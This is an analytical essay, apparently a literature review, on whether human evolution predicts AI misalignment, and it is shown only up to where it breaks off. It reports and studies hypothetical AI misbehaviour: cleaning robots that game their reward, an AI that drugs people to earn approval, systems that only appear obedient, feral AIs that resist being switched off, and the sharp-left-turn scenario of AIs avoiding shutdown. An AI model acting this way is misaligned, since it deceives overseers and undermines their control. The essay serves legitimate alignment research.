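Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is more forceful than Hubinger and colleagues, who write "may". It argues that even very hard training on an exact loss function doesn't put that function inside the AI as a goal. Yudkowsky says this is what happened in human evolution, "the only case we know about", and that there are deep theoretical reasons to expect it again. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), uses the example of apes that ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and couldn't have understood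 how either helped their genes. When their descendants came to understand this, they didn't adopt it as their reason for eating and having sex, but invented condoms and went on enjoying good food.

### Why sweetness and sex once worked

Ripe fruit contains more sugar than unripe fruit and so supplies more energy. Apes that liked sweet things therefore ate better, as Spector (2015) explains in *The evolutionary reason humans crave sugar*, and the biologist Daniel Lieberman calls the craving "deep, deep ancient". Apes didn't need to know anything about energy, because liking sweetness reliably led them to nourishing food as long as nearly everything sweet was nourishing. Sucralose, a sweetener with no nutritional value, breaks that link. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) gives sucralose as one of the book's main examples.

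Sex is a similar case. The brain makes sex pleasurable without checking whether a child could result, and people have no instinctive disgust at condoms, as Yudkowsky noted in an earlier essay on Read the Sequences. When few people could prevent pregnancy, such a check would have made little difference to how many children people had.

Hubinger and colleagues offer two explanations for why selection didn't produce people who simply wanted to spread their genes. The first is that pursuing that goal directly would take a lot of thinking. A child who cared only about fitness would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Selection instead produced children who feel pain, so they can avoid such injuries without that calculation and put their brains to better use.

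The second explanation is that early humans had no way to learn that DNA existed, let alone how their actions affected its spread. For them to want genetic fitness, the genome would have had to specify a model of it. The desires to eat and to avoid pain are much easier to build in because they are closely connected to what the senses already detect.

Evolutionary psychologists reached a similar view by another route. According to a comment on Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), biologists before the 1980s often used a helpful simplification, modelling animals as if they were trying to maximize fitness. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby then replaced this model with the idea that animals have many separate adaptations, each responding to something that was statistically linked to fitness, such as food, mates or kin.

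The drives that stood in for fitness diverged from it at different times and to different degrees. Yudkowsky emphasizes how late this happened. By his rough count, modern humans have existed for 50,000 years and did not farm for about the first 40,000, and effective contraception came much later. An observer watching them for most of that time might have concluded that their drives served fitness well. Jacob Cannell, who opposes the argument, replies in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) that something like the condom is at least 5,000 years old and that many ancient and tribal peoples knew of herbal methods. If so, contraception existed long before birth rates fell sharply, and the change was less sudden than Yudkowsky suggests. But cheap and reliable contraception is recent, and it is what lets large numbers of people separate sex from childbearing for most of their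 lives.

### The same pattern in a machine

These explanations are not limited to sugar and sex. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that has learned to value sweeping dusty floors. It does well in training because sweeping makes floors clean. If it later finds that it can scatter the dust again, it will do so to keep sweeping. Another robot values the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. It also cleans well until it discovers that it can fill the vacuum faster with soil from a potted plant.

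Such goals can be hard to distinguish through training even when the data contain a clue about which one is rewarded. Suppose that a button is the only way to turn on a lamp, the lamp always lights ten seconds after a press, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay shows that the reward is for the light. But an agent that wants to press the button and one that wants light will both press as often as they can and earn the same reward.

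*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) presents a small mathematical model in which valuing a means even a little too much does the greatest harm possible. An agent moves among three states. In the ordinary state its reward is 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with only a small probability ε. Leaving takes it to the means, where its reward is −1 per step. From there it can stay or go on to the end, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the ordinary state.

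Suppose ε is 0.01 and M is 100. An agent that always moves on takes an average of 102 steps per round, 100 of them in the ordinary state. It earns 100 − 1 = 99 per round, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose that a faulty reward function gives the means a reward of 5 instead of −1. A full round now earns 105, or about 1.03 per step, but staying at the means earns 5 per step. The agent that maximizes the faulty reward will stay there forever. Its true reward will be −1 at every step, which is the worst any policy can do.

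Marklund and colleagues study reward functions that an AI learns from people's choices. An assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream might conclude that she likes vegetables, when she dislikes them and eats them to be healthy. Mistaking a means for an end causes trouble when the end is valuable but can't be reached often, while the means is easy to repeat and worth little by itself.

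Human reproduction has roughly that form. A birth takes nine months and then years of care, while sex is easy to repeat. For most of human history, though, a fertile couple couldn't stay at the means (sex) for long, because it tended to lead to pregnancy. Contraception added the option of staying. The model usefully illustrates how a harmless stand-in can become harmful when a single new option appears. It provides little evidence of how often that happens, since the three states were chosen to make the effect as clear as possible and the result was proved only for that case. The agent in the model also maximizes one quantity without limit, whereas most people who use contraception want other things as well, often including children at some point.

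### An existence proof and a forecast

The evolution argument is strongest when it claims only that selecting for a score can produce a capable planner that pursues something else. A single example is enough to prove this. Hubinger and colleagues use evolution this way, calling it "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" that they do not expect to survive intense scrutiny. In their conclusion, they describe the whole work as "still only speculative", since advanced AI systems might not be optimizers at all. Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts the weak claim that this kind of mismatch can occur.

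Even this weak claim implies that developers can't conclude from a model's good behavior throughout training alone that it has the goals they trained it to have. They need other evidence, such as tests in unfamiliar situations or an understanding of what happens inside the network.

Evolution supports a forecast that advanced AI will be misaligned only if whatever separated people's aims from fitness also operates in AI training. Limited time and computation for thinking probably do operate there. A child with a sore toe does better by avoiding pain than by working out how the injury affects its genetic fitness, and an AI with limited computing time likewise does better with ready-made aims than by deriving each step from a distant objective. But early humans also didn't know about genes, and this has no close parallel in a language model, which reads a great deal about what people want before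 anyone trains it on a reward. Hubinger and colleagues themselves point out that evolution seems to differ from machine learning here, since it had to pass everything through DNA.

Yudkowsky anticipates this reply, saying that people who dismiss the comparison because training has less of an information bottleneck give little weight to the only observed case of a search producing general intelligence. That is a reasonable complaint against anyone who has no evidence of their own. But if AI training lacks part of what caused the human outcome, that outcome is a poorer guide, even if it is the only one.

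He also has an argument that doesn't depend on apes. Training corrects a system's false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions. But it doesn't correct a goal that produces the right behaviour in every training case, even if that goal would produce terrible behaviour elsewhere. He therefore expects abilities to carry over to new situations better than good aims do, an idea that Soares developed into the "sharp left turn". The asymmetry is real, and human history illustrates it. The size of the effect would depend on how varied the training is and which goals are easiest for a network to learn, and we can't infer either from human evolution.

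Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on a slightly different idea, that the results of such a process are hard to predict. In Robin Hanson's paraphrase in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), you can't infer much about what a mind will want outside the conditions that formed it just from knowing that selection or training produced it. Nobody could easily have predicted ice cream or the peacock's tail. The tail shows how surprising the products of a simple criterion can be, but it is a poor example of a creature departing from fitness, because peahens prefer males with impressive tails, so the tail helps its owner reproduce.

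We can't expect disaster just because we can't predict what an AI will want. Yudkowsky and Soares add the premise that only a tiny share of possible drives would be good for people if a very powerful AI acted on them. AI Frontiers illustrates their fear with an AI that developers reward when people express approval. Once the AI has more control over its surroundings, it finds that it can get more approval by drugging people. Evolution offers little help in judging whether most possible drives are that dangerous, which is a question about AI and power.

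### Did evolution fail at all?

Some critics reject the premise that the human story is one of failure. Cannell estimates that humans have done over 10,000 times better than a typical species of great ape, as measured by the number of copies of their genes. The human population, at more than eight billion, is also over 10,000 times that of any ape species with fewer than 800,000 members. Cannell argues that if evolution is like an AI developer, the equivalent of an AI catastrophe would have been a species that became intelligent and then died out because it stopped reproducing, but nobody has found ruins left by such a species.

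The absence of ruins is weak evidence, because there is also no sign that any other species reached this stage and survived. The record therefore contains only one case, which has gone well so far, and it can't show that such cases usually go well. Cannell accepts that if humans had died out in this way, nobody would be here to discuss it.

A more basic objection is that Cannell counts the wrong thing, because selection within a species favors genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the species grows. TekhneMakre, a commenter on his post, illustrates this with two imaginary genes. Gene A gives its carriers slightly more offspring than their neighbors, but each copy slightly reduces the number of offspring everyone has, including carriers. Gene B has the opposite effects. Gene A will spread through the whole species, even if this drives the species extinct, and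 gene B will disappear, although it would have made the species more numerous.

Cannell finds it absurd to call a gene successful if it takes over a population while shrinking it from a million to ten. He adds that selection also acts between groups and species, where such a gene can lose. Selection does act at those levels, but the selection that shaped human drives acted mostly among individuals of the same species, and inclusive fitness measures success at that level. The size of the human population therefore reflects how the species has fared, not what individual people are trying to do.

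The choices individuals make are more informative. Between 1950 and 2023, births per woman fell in every region of the world. In the most industrialized regions, they fell from roughly three or four to two or fewer, according to *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. One commenter who replied to Cannell put the world average at 2.3 at the time of the debate, slightly above the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population steady. The commenter expected groups that have more children to replace groups that have fewer, until selection restored the desire for large families. Another commenter answered that culture is changing family size much faster than genes can.

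Yudkowsky and Soares give examples of people not trying to spread their genes. Sperm banks have to pay their donors, although a man who wanted to spread his genes would pay the bank. Most tyrants could have had thousands of children but didn't try. Cannell replies that some people do seem to aim at something close to fitness, such as the nobles who cared so much about bloodlines. But their interest in lineage was often also an interest in land and rank.

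Soares says that he and his opponents are partly answering different questions. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, he grants that people care a great deal about their children, and claims only that they regularly give up some fitness for other things. He asks readers to imagine an offer to replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that serves survival and reproduction better. Most would refuse, for reasons unrelated to how many descendants they expected. He then imagines an offer that a true fitness maximizer would be delighted to accept, which is to kill the reader and use the same atoms to build something that spreads the reader's genes as efficiently as possible.

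The book's supplement adds a thought experiment that has drawn more criticism. Suppose doctors could replace all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecules that prevented every disease and left the child's personality unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares think most parents would eventually accept the treatment, and that this would show they never cared about genes. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that selection acts on heritable traits, whatever molecule carries them. Organisms don't fill their cells with spare copies of their DNA, though doing so would take almost no resources, because the copies would produce no extra descendants. If the treated children passed on their parents' traits in some other way, it is far from clear that the parents would have failed by evolution's standard.

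This is a good objection to the DNA example, but it doesn't apply to the sperm bank example, since a donor's children inherit both his DNA and his traits. The critic also suggests that a stronger drive to reproduce might have left humans with less time for the inventions that made large populations possible, though nobody can measure that. Probably the fairest assessment comes from a commenter on the post, who says that people have far more children than creatures with random goals would, but far fewer than they could.

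Kaj Sotala makes a more radical objection in the title of a 2023 post, *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. Byrnes lists it among several replies in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), along with Katja Grace's *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024). If Sotala is right, fitness measures how strongly selection acts, and evolution had no goal for people to depart from. Particular traits, such as a liking for sweetness, spread among human ancestors, and people still have those traits.

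Soares agrees that evolution can't want anything, but this doesn't reassure him, because an AI might likewise decide that its developers' wishes were too confused to count as a goal. The warning also doesn't require evolution to have a target. A liking for sweetness spread because it led apes to energy, and it now leads people to sucralose. AI developers likewise choose a training method for its effects in training, and they need those effects to continue once the AI has new options. But without a target, we can no longer say that evolution aimed at one thing and got another, and much of the argument's rhetorical force comes from that phrasing.

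### Would partial success be enough?

Soares doesn't think it would help much if an AI were partly aligned with people, as people may be partly aligned with fitness. He expects a small difference in aims to grow as a system gains power, a point he also made on the podcast Clearer Thinking. His reason is that the best possible outcome by one standard is usually far from the best by another. Parents who love their children would still love them if the children gave up their genomes. In the same way, he suggests, an AI that cared about something close to friendship or fun might satisfy that concern in a way that no person would value.

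He also sets out his opponents' best answer, which is that an AI will have limited computing power and will operate among other intelligent agents, who will treat it better if they can trust it. Similar pressures made people fairly honest and cooperative, so developers might be able to give an AI at least those qualities. On this view, an AI that was kind to everyone would be acceptable even if its interests differed from ours.

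Yudkowsky and Soares think this misunderstands where human kindness came from. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another supplement to the book, they guess that human ancestors predicted one another by using their own brains as a model, and came to feel some of what they imagined others feeling. That would explain why people wince when someone else drops a rock on their foot. An AI doesn't start with a humanlike brain to use as a model, so it may learn to predict pain without being troubled by it. Most evolved animals aren't especially kind either. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* gives the example of lions, which routinely kill the cubs of other lions.

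They acknowledge that this account of empathy is oversimplified and that the truth is probably more complicated. If it is roughly right, it gives us less reason to expect that any intelligent system living among others will become kind. It also weakens their use of evolution to forecast AI, because it makes human values depend on accidents of primate history that AI training won't repeat. These may include some of the accidents that made people indifferent to their genes, as well as those that made them kind.

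## Does machine training resemble evolution or a lifetime of learning?

Accidents of primate history can help predict AI only if training resembles evolution, the process in which they happened. Steven Byrnes and Quintin Pope think it mostly doesn't, and they compare training to the learning within one person's lifetime. Byrnes is mainly concerned with how people will build an AGI, and Pope with where a trained system gets its values.

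### Three ingredients of an evolved AGI

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes spells out what engineers would have to do to produce AGI in the way that evolution produced people. He lists three ingredients:

1. Programmers run an automated search, which he calls the outer algorithm, and it finds another algorithm, the inner one.
2. The search is the lead designer. It does most of the real design work, so the programmers look at the result and can't tell how it learns or plans.
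3. The inner algorithm is the whole AGI. It can work out the answer to a hard new question without any further help from the search.

Human evolution had all three. Natural selection produced the brain from scratch, and people can answer a hard question without evolving further.

Byrnes thinks AGI may well have two of these ingredients, but he doesn't expect all three together. Engineers might let a search choose a network's number of layers or its learning rate, but the search would only be adjusting an algorithm that people had designed. Or an AGI might keep learning for as long as it works, as people do. For example, someone who believes that higher prices reduce demand, and then reads that a minimum wage often doesn't cause unemployment, revises their understanding of economics to fit both and uses it from then on. The learning algorithm would be part of such an AGI's intelligence, so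 the inner algorithm wouldn't be the whole AGI.

His evidence comes partly from the history of engineering. People who wanted to build a machine with flapping wings studied birds and aerodynamics, built something and fixed what went wrong, rather than generating thousands of random body plans and keeping the ones that flew best. The Wright brothers also borrowed ideas from soaring birds. People likewise invented TD learning and all the other well-known learning algorithms. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, combines many such methods, and people wrote all of them, except perhaps for the values of some settings.

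Engineers already use automated search to build programs that recognize pictures, but Byrnes argues that it is less suited to building a learning algorithm. Search works best for programs that take little computation to run and are too complicated for anyone to write. A picture classifier meets both conditions, because it can run thousands of times a second and has to capture the shape and colour of every kind of truck. A learning algorithm meets neither, because it may need weeks on a supercomputer and rests on a few simple principles, such as that things seen once are likely to appear again. If each candidate AGI had to learn for a year before anyone could judge it, a search that tried them one after another would have ten results after a decade, which might be enough to adjust a few settings but not to design the algorithm.

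Readers of the post disputed several of these points. One mentioned a 2021 project by Co-Reyes and colleagues, in which an automated search rediscovered TD learning. Byrnes replied that the search had chosen only one formula within what he guessed were thousands of lines of human-written code, and that the researchers had deliberately made TD learning one of the options. Another reader said that AI differs from aviation because it already relies on enormous automated searches, and its products have improved greatly with little change to the search. Byrnes accepted that the historical argument has limits, but he thought that inventions such as the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, were important changes to the outer algorithm.

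Byrnes also expects an evolved AGI to run slowly. If it needed a kind of memory that its programmers hadn't provided, the search might have to build one out of matrix multiplications, which would be far slower than the memory already on the chip. He thinks the whole system could run several orders of magnitude slower. One reader, however, thought a well-chosen network would lose much less than a factor of ten in speed on almost any useful algorithm.

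Inner misalignment could still be a problem even if Byrnes is right about how people will build AGI. One reader rejected evolution as a model of how AGI will be developed but still used it as an example of how a trained system's aims can differ from its training objective. Byrnes replied that his post was only about how AGI will be developed. He still expects inner misalignment, but between the brain's reward circuits and the cortex that learns from them. He has also said that few people now hold the view he was arguing against, which was more common before large language models.

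### Screening off

Pope addresses the question Byrnes left open. He argues that natural selection shaped people's values only through their brains' learning rules and rewards, so someone who knew a particular person's learning rules, rewards and life history would learn nothing more about that person's values from studying evolution. Pope says this knowledge would "screen off" evolution's influence.

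Suppose, for example, that a man's mother carries one copy of a rare gene variant, and his father and wife carry none. He has a 1/2 chance of carrying it, so his child has a 1/4 chance. If his mother had two copies, he would certainly carry one, and his child's chance would be 1/2. The grandmother's genes therefore matter to the prediction. But a test showing that the man has exactly one copy screens off the grandmother's genes, because his child's chance is then 1/2 whether she has one copy or two.

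Pope argues that evolution shaped human values through the brain's learning rules and reward circuits, so if we fully understood those, knowing about evolution wouldn't help us predict people's values any better. The logic is sound, but neuroscientists can't yet list everything that the brain rewards, so knowing that human ancestors needed sugar still helps to explain why children like sweets. The argument is also about predicting people. To predict an AI, we have to know whether training shapes it more as evolution shaped human values or as a person's rewards shape their values. Pope gives five reasons for choosing the second, and they vary a good deal in strength.

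### Direct correction and the size of the genome

Pope's main reason is that gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's parameters, changes the system that does the thinking, as learning does in a brain, while selection changes only the genome. If a chatbot gives a cruel answer, its developers can make that answer less likely. A mutation could at most make its carriers slightly less inclined to cruelty in general, or slightly more sensitive to other people's disapproval.

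Jacob Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, defends the opposite comparison. He points out that evolution, under certain assumptions, is a form of gradient descent. For a single trait, biologists write this as

Δz = σ² × d(ln W)/dz

where z is the population's average for the trait, σ² is the heritable variance in it and W is average fitness. If the heritable variance in beak length is 0.5 mm² and each extra millimetre raises fitness by 10 percent, the average beak grows by about 0.05 mm in a generation. Training likewise moves each parameter a small step in the direction that improves the score.

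The mathematical likeness is real, but it doesn't answer Pope's argument, which is about what each process changes. Selection-like processes also occur in learning and growth, so finding one doesn't tell us whether we are looking at something like evolution, learning or growth. According to *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025), a growing body often produces many versions of a small structure and keeps the ones that work. The paper also describes training as selection among the random patterns in an untrained network. According to the paper, though, a body can produce new variants locally whenever it needs them, while a new pressure on a trained network affects the whole network and can disrupt what it has already learned.

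Pope also thinks that size matters, because networks with more parameters learn differently. He says the genome's 3 billion letters are few compared with the parameters of a modern network, let alone the connections in a brain. Llama 3.1 405B, an open language model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters, about 135 times as many as the genome has letters. The brain has 100 trillion or so connections, about 250 times as many as the model has parameters. By ratio, the model is slightly closer to the genome than to the brain, so the numbers support his argument less than they seem to. Larger models are closer to the brain, but nobody has shown that letters, parameters and connections can be meaningfully compared on one scale.

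Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the genome is a bottleneck but draw a much gloomier conclusion from it. In an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that human ancestors did better when others thought they were good friends. A small genome couldn't hold a complete guide to faking friendship, so genes that made people real friends were an easier solution. Gradient descent has room for vast numbers of conversational patterns, so it can produce friendly behaviour without friendship. If this argument is right, the difference Pope stresses between training and evolution weakens his reason to expect humanlike values from training.

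This is a serious objection, but it doesn't account for the brain's capacity. A child's brain can hold far more information than a genome, and the child has years to learn when lying is useful. Yet many people grow up to dislike lying even when they could get away with it. Either ordinary learning doesn't always find the most advantageous way to deceive, or the genome gives people rewards that keep them honest. If the genome does this, AI developers would have to supply something similar.

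### How much evidence people provide

Pope argues that studying people should teach us more about how values form than studying human evolution. Our species evolved only once, but there are billions of people, each with a somewhat different brain and upbringing. He adds that people are also a more varied sample of possible learning processes than a single evolutionary history, though he grants that they all occupy a tiny part of the range of possible minds.

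Nearly all people inherit similar reward circuits and grow up among others who feed and teach them, so billions of people are not billions of independent tests. They provide plenty of evidence about how different childhoods affect a human brain, but very little about what would happen with a reward function unlike any a human has had, which is the case AI developers most need to understand. On that question, the rare people with unusual drives are more informative than another million typical ones. Evolution also produced millions of other species, but none of them can understand what fitness is and then ignore it.

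Pope's next reason is that scientists can study learning as it happens and intervene in it. They can't observe what human ancestors ate, feared or competed over, and they still disagree about why people became so intelligent. This is largely right, since researchers can't run anything like the dopamine-stimulation experiments on human ancestors. But the most revealing of those experiments used rats and mice, because researchers aren't allowed to alter a child's reward system to see how it affects the adult.

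Researchers can also simulate evolution on a computer. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) describes a two-level simulation in which evolution sets a network's starting state and the network then learns. Offspring do not inherit the connections their parent learned, which makes the simulation closer to biological evolution than the many genetic algorithms that evolve a finished network. Simulations of this kind could show when a learner's aims match the score that evolution selects for. Evolution is therefore more open to experiment than Pope suggests, although simulations can't recover the particular history that produced people.

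### A concept no ancestor had

Pope's last and most original reason is that selection could not have made early humans care about genetic fitness. As Hubinger and colleagues noted, early humans had no way to learn about it. Pope adds that none of them could therefore care about it more than their neighbours did, and selection can only work on differences between individuals. In the equation above, σ² was zero for this trait, so Δz was zero too, however many descendants such a desire might have brought. Pope also quotes Turner's version of the argument, which is that a reward cannot strengthen someone's thoughts about fitness during learning if they never have any.

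A language model already has concepts of honesty and kindness when developers begin to reward it for honest and kind behavior, so this explanation doesn't imply that training will usually miss its target.

The argument removes one obstacle but doesn't rule out others. Even people who understand genetic fitness rarely come to want it, because their rewards have already led them to want other things. An AI might likewise know exactly what its developers mean by honesty but care about something else. It also matters whether an AI learns concepts before it receives rewards. The brain-like AGI that Byrnes expects would start with no concepts, so its early rewards would strengthen whatever crude aims it could form at that point. Some human values are also hard to define, even for people who hold them. One of Pope's readers asked how developers could train an AI to value doing what is right when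 philosophers disagree about what that means.

To predict how an AI's values will relate to its training, Pope gave roughly 60 percent of the weight to evidence from human learning, 4 percent to human evolution and 36 percent to everything else, including economics, game theory, microbial ecology and existing machine learning. He said he hadn't considered the numbers very deeply. He later added a note saying that he had moved a lot of the weight to results from machine learning after learning more about deep learning theory, but he gave no new figures.

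Under the original weights, human learning is fifteen times as informative as evolution. The directness of training and the missing concept of fitness both support a large gap. The billions of people and the size of the genome support it much less. His later change seems right whatever the ratio should be, because researchers can experiment on a trained network without arguing about which part of nature it resembles.

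### Ancient and modern people as separate training runs

In his 2023 reply to Yudkowsky, Pope also argued that a modern person has a new brain, which learned everything it knows in the modern world, and is not an ancient person in new surroundings. He therefore rejects how defenders of the evolution analogy often describe the move from the ancestral world to the modern one, as a case of a system that behaved well in training and then went wrong in use. Pope says that no such system existed.

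Pope thinks the change from ancient to modern people is like the difference between two models trained with the same code on different data. Suppose a company trained a spam filter on emails from 2005, then used the same code to train a new one on emails from 2025. The two filters would behave differently, but that difference wouldn't show how either handles unfamiliar input. The company could learn that about the old filter by running it on new emails and looking at its mistakes. In this analogy, the genome corresponds to the code, the connections in a brain to the filter's parameters, and a modern childhood to the 2025 emails.

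In Pope's ice cream example, people learned to want ice cream by eating it, not by learning to want fruit and honey in an ancient forest and then unexpectedly extending that desire to ice cream. Two systems trained on different data usually differ more than one system does between two situations, so Pope thinks treating the two systems as one makes trained systems look less predictable than they are.

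Pope is right about most of the differences between ancient and modern people, but some changes did take place within a single lifetime. The first women to take the contraceptive pill, which arrived in 1960, had all grown up without it. They were already trained systems in a new situation, and many of them used the pill to separate sex from pregnancy. Their behaviour departed from evolutionary fitness but not from anything their own brains had been rewarding, so it fits Pope's view that learned values carry over.

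Comparing two training runs is also more relevant to AI than Pope allows, because developers reuse much of the same code, and often the same kinds of reward, to train the next model on new data and new tasks. A reward function that produced good behaviour in one generation could produce something else in the next, much as the genes behind our taste for sugar worked well until sweets became easy to get. Developers therefore have reason to test each new model afresh, even if the reward hasn't changed.

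### A learner inside the model

Comparing training to a lifetime of learning also has a weakness, because a model can learn after training has ended. A language model shown a few examples of a task it has never seen can often do the next one correctly, although none of its parameters change. This is called in-context learning, and it became famous with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. Training produced this ability without anyone programming it, much as evolution produced brains that can learn.

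Buckman compares gradient descent with evolution, and in-context learning with what a person learns in life. He notes that pretraining takes far more text than anyone could read, and that teaching a network one new skill can suddenly ruin another. A person learns a skill from an explanation or a few examples and rarely loses it all at once. In-context learning is similarly quick. Buckman admits that his comparison fits badly in one respect, because a language model begins each conversation knowing far more than a newborn.

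In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early days, tells Patel that pretraining is "crappy evolution" because it is a practical way to reach a starting point from which a system can learn more. Patel objects that evolution doesn't give people knowledge, only an algorithm for finding it. Karpathy answers that pretraining both fills the network with knowledge and builds the circuits that let it learn from its context. He would like to remove some of the knowledge and keep the circuits.

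Patel also compares how much a model stores per token during training and while reading a prompt. One version of Meta's Llama 3 has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its parameters store about 0.07 bits per training token. While reading a prompt, the model stores about 320 kilobytes per token, roughly 35 million times as much. Similarly, a genome keeps almost nothing from any one generation, while a person can remember a morning in detail. However, these figures measure storage, not learning, and much of what the model stores about a prompt may be redundant.

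Byrnes foresaw this case in 2021 and said that if it led to AGI, the evolution analogy might be all right. He thought that unlikely, partly because a system that already knows what is in a biology textbook has little reason to learn from reading it. Evolution avoided this problem because the genome is too small to hold the textbook. CSHL, the laboratory where Anthony Zador studies this "genomic bottleneck", suggests that the limit may be an advantage, since it forces people to adapt. Language models learned to learn without such a limit, probably because much of the text on the internet can't be predicted from knowledge alone. To guess the next line of a new story, for example, a model has to learn from the story itself who the characters are.

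Byrnes also doubts how far this kind of learning can go. He compares a model's context to a person's working memory, which can combine familiar ideas but can't hold a whole new subject. Someone who takes a job repairing bicycles gradually learns thousands of connected facts, such as how a loose chain looks and how it feels to the rider. Byrnes thinks a system must change its parameters to build up knowledge like that. One reader answered that an AI could write what it learned into an external memory and consult it later. Another found it odd that an AI might store its English in its parameters and its French, learned later, somewhere else entirely.

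The two sides agreed that much depends on whether an efficient AGI can work without changing its parameters after training. Language models now handle far longer contexts than GPT-3 did, and many agents keep notes in files, so learning without parameter changes matters more than it did when Byrnes wrote. To that extent, Buckman's comparison is stronger now.

The comparison between training and evolution has gained less support as a claim about values. Evolution built a learner and gave it a reward function, and the warning about fitness concerns what that reward function led people to want. A model can learn a task from its context without having an internal reward function. It could be continuing a pattern or, as Karpathy suggests, running something like a small gradient descent inside its layers. If researchers found that training had built an internal reward that gave a model new aims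 as it worked, the middle column of the table in the first section would describe that model much better.

### What evolution did for human learning

Even if training resembles a lifetime of learning, the fact that most people turn out tolerably kind offers only limited reassurance about AI. Human learning begins with reward circuits that natural selection adjusted over an immense number of lives. Children whose circuits made them impossible to live with tended to leave fewer descendants. An engineer writing a reward function for an AI has no such history to rely on.

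A reader of Pope's essay imagined a snake with human intelligence that grew up in human society. Pope agreed that it would probably value very different things from a person, because it would have different reward circuits. He explained that his 60 percent measured how useful human learning is as evidence, not how much of a person's character comes from experience. But we only know what human learning produces when it starts from human rewards, and an AI will start from different ones.

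Byrnes's comparison has the same consequence because it gives engineers evolution's role. If they do it badly, the resemblance between training and childhood won't help. Byrnes said he had no idea whether an AGI designed by people would be easier to make safe than one found by a blind search.

Another reply to Pope is that evolution may have succeeded only because it solved an easier problem. On this view, selection never solved the difficult problem of making people want many descendants. It kept whatever easier desires, such as those for food and affection, worked well enough at the time. It could also try millions of variants with little danger that one failure would end everything.

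Pope's supporters find the same facts encouraging. Developers can also choose targets that are easy to learn, and they have many written examples of people being helpful and honest. Yudkowsky has proposed copying a strawberry cell by cell as a test task. Pope thinks it would be much harder to train an AI to care only about that than to train it to be helpful and honest, because no person has ever had such a goal. He sees no reason to expect a training method to instill every goal equally well.

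The disagreement is about whether the easy targets are good enough. Natural selection had no target set in advance, so anything that spread could count as a success, but developers do have a target. For a chatbot, they may only need a model that is helpful in ordinary conversations, but they would want much more from a system that ran a power grid or trained its own successor. Human learning provides little evidence about such systems, because no one's upbringing has prepared them for so much power with so little supervision.

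### Natural selection among AI systems

Some people also claim that AI systems are themselves subject to natural selection. This claim is about which finished systems people keep, copy and build on, not whether gradient descent resembles evolution, so it could be true even if training a system were exactly like raising a child. A reader of Byrnes's post suggested adding a row for this at the top of his table, with genomes competing over millions of generations on one side and software competing in an industry on the other.

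The idea that machines evolve is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world". In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI development meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, some must survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that cause this difference. AI systems vary, companies drop the less successful ones, and new models inherit a lot from old ones. Since natural selection tends to favour selfishness, with altruism arising only in special conditions, Hendrycks expects competition to produce AIs that look after themselves at our expense.

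In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but think the conclusion doesn't follow. They borrow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, variation is blind, changes are small and each individual inherits only from its parents. AI companies make large changes on purpose and copy good ideas from their rivals' systems as readily as from their own earlier ones. Above all, people foresee some of a change's effects before making it.

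Boudry and Friederich prefer to compare AI development with domestication. Farmers decide which animals breed, and they can select for docility and obedience. Competition to breed can be fierce, but a bull that attacks its owner is unlikely to be chosen. Genes for docility are "selfish" in the narrow sense that applies to every gene that spreads, but they don't make the cow selfish. Boudry and Friederich argue that a fiercely competitive market likewise need not produce ruthless products, and they discuss aviation and nuclear energy as other risky technologies that developed under competition.

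This is a good answer to the claim that competition alone makes AIs selfish, but it assumes that buyers and developers can see the traits they are selecting for. A farmer soon finds out which bull is dangerous, whereas a company choosing between two AI systems sees mostly their work and outward behaviour, so it could favour a system that only appears obedient. This is the same problem as inner misalignment, except that customers do the selecting instead of gradient descent.

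Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AIs "went feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision. No breeder would remove the aggressive ones, so selection would favour the systems best at surviving and making more copies, including those that resisted attempts to switch them off.

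## Does the rise of human ability foretell a jump in AI?

Some people use human history to forecast how quickly AI will gain abilities. People 100,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today, and they made stone tools. Their descendants have walked on the moon, and no other animal has done anything comparable. If AI followed the same course, a system could go from useful to overwhelmingly powerful in a short time.

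### Soares's forecast

Nate Soares named this forecast the "sharp left turn". He guesses that some team will eventually train an AI that works well far outside the situations its training covered. It would master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and would need no training for its most impressive feats. Humans, similarly, reached the moon without many generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. Soares thinks such gains can be abrupt because animal abilities jumped sharply when humans arrived. With their machines, people fly faster and higher than any bird and move heavier loads than any elephant.

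Soares also predicts that an AI's good behaviour will break down when its abilities leap ahead. He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AIs in video games. The AIs pursue objectives written in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, and answer moral questions well, so the developers decide that alignment is easy. Then the AIs' abilities leap ahead, and they start trying to avoid being shut down. Soares expects this because he thinks many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, but nothing comparable pulls an AI's goals towards its developers' goals.

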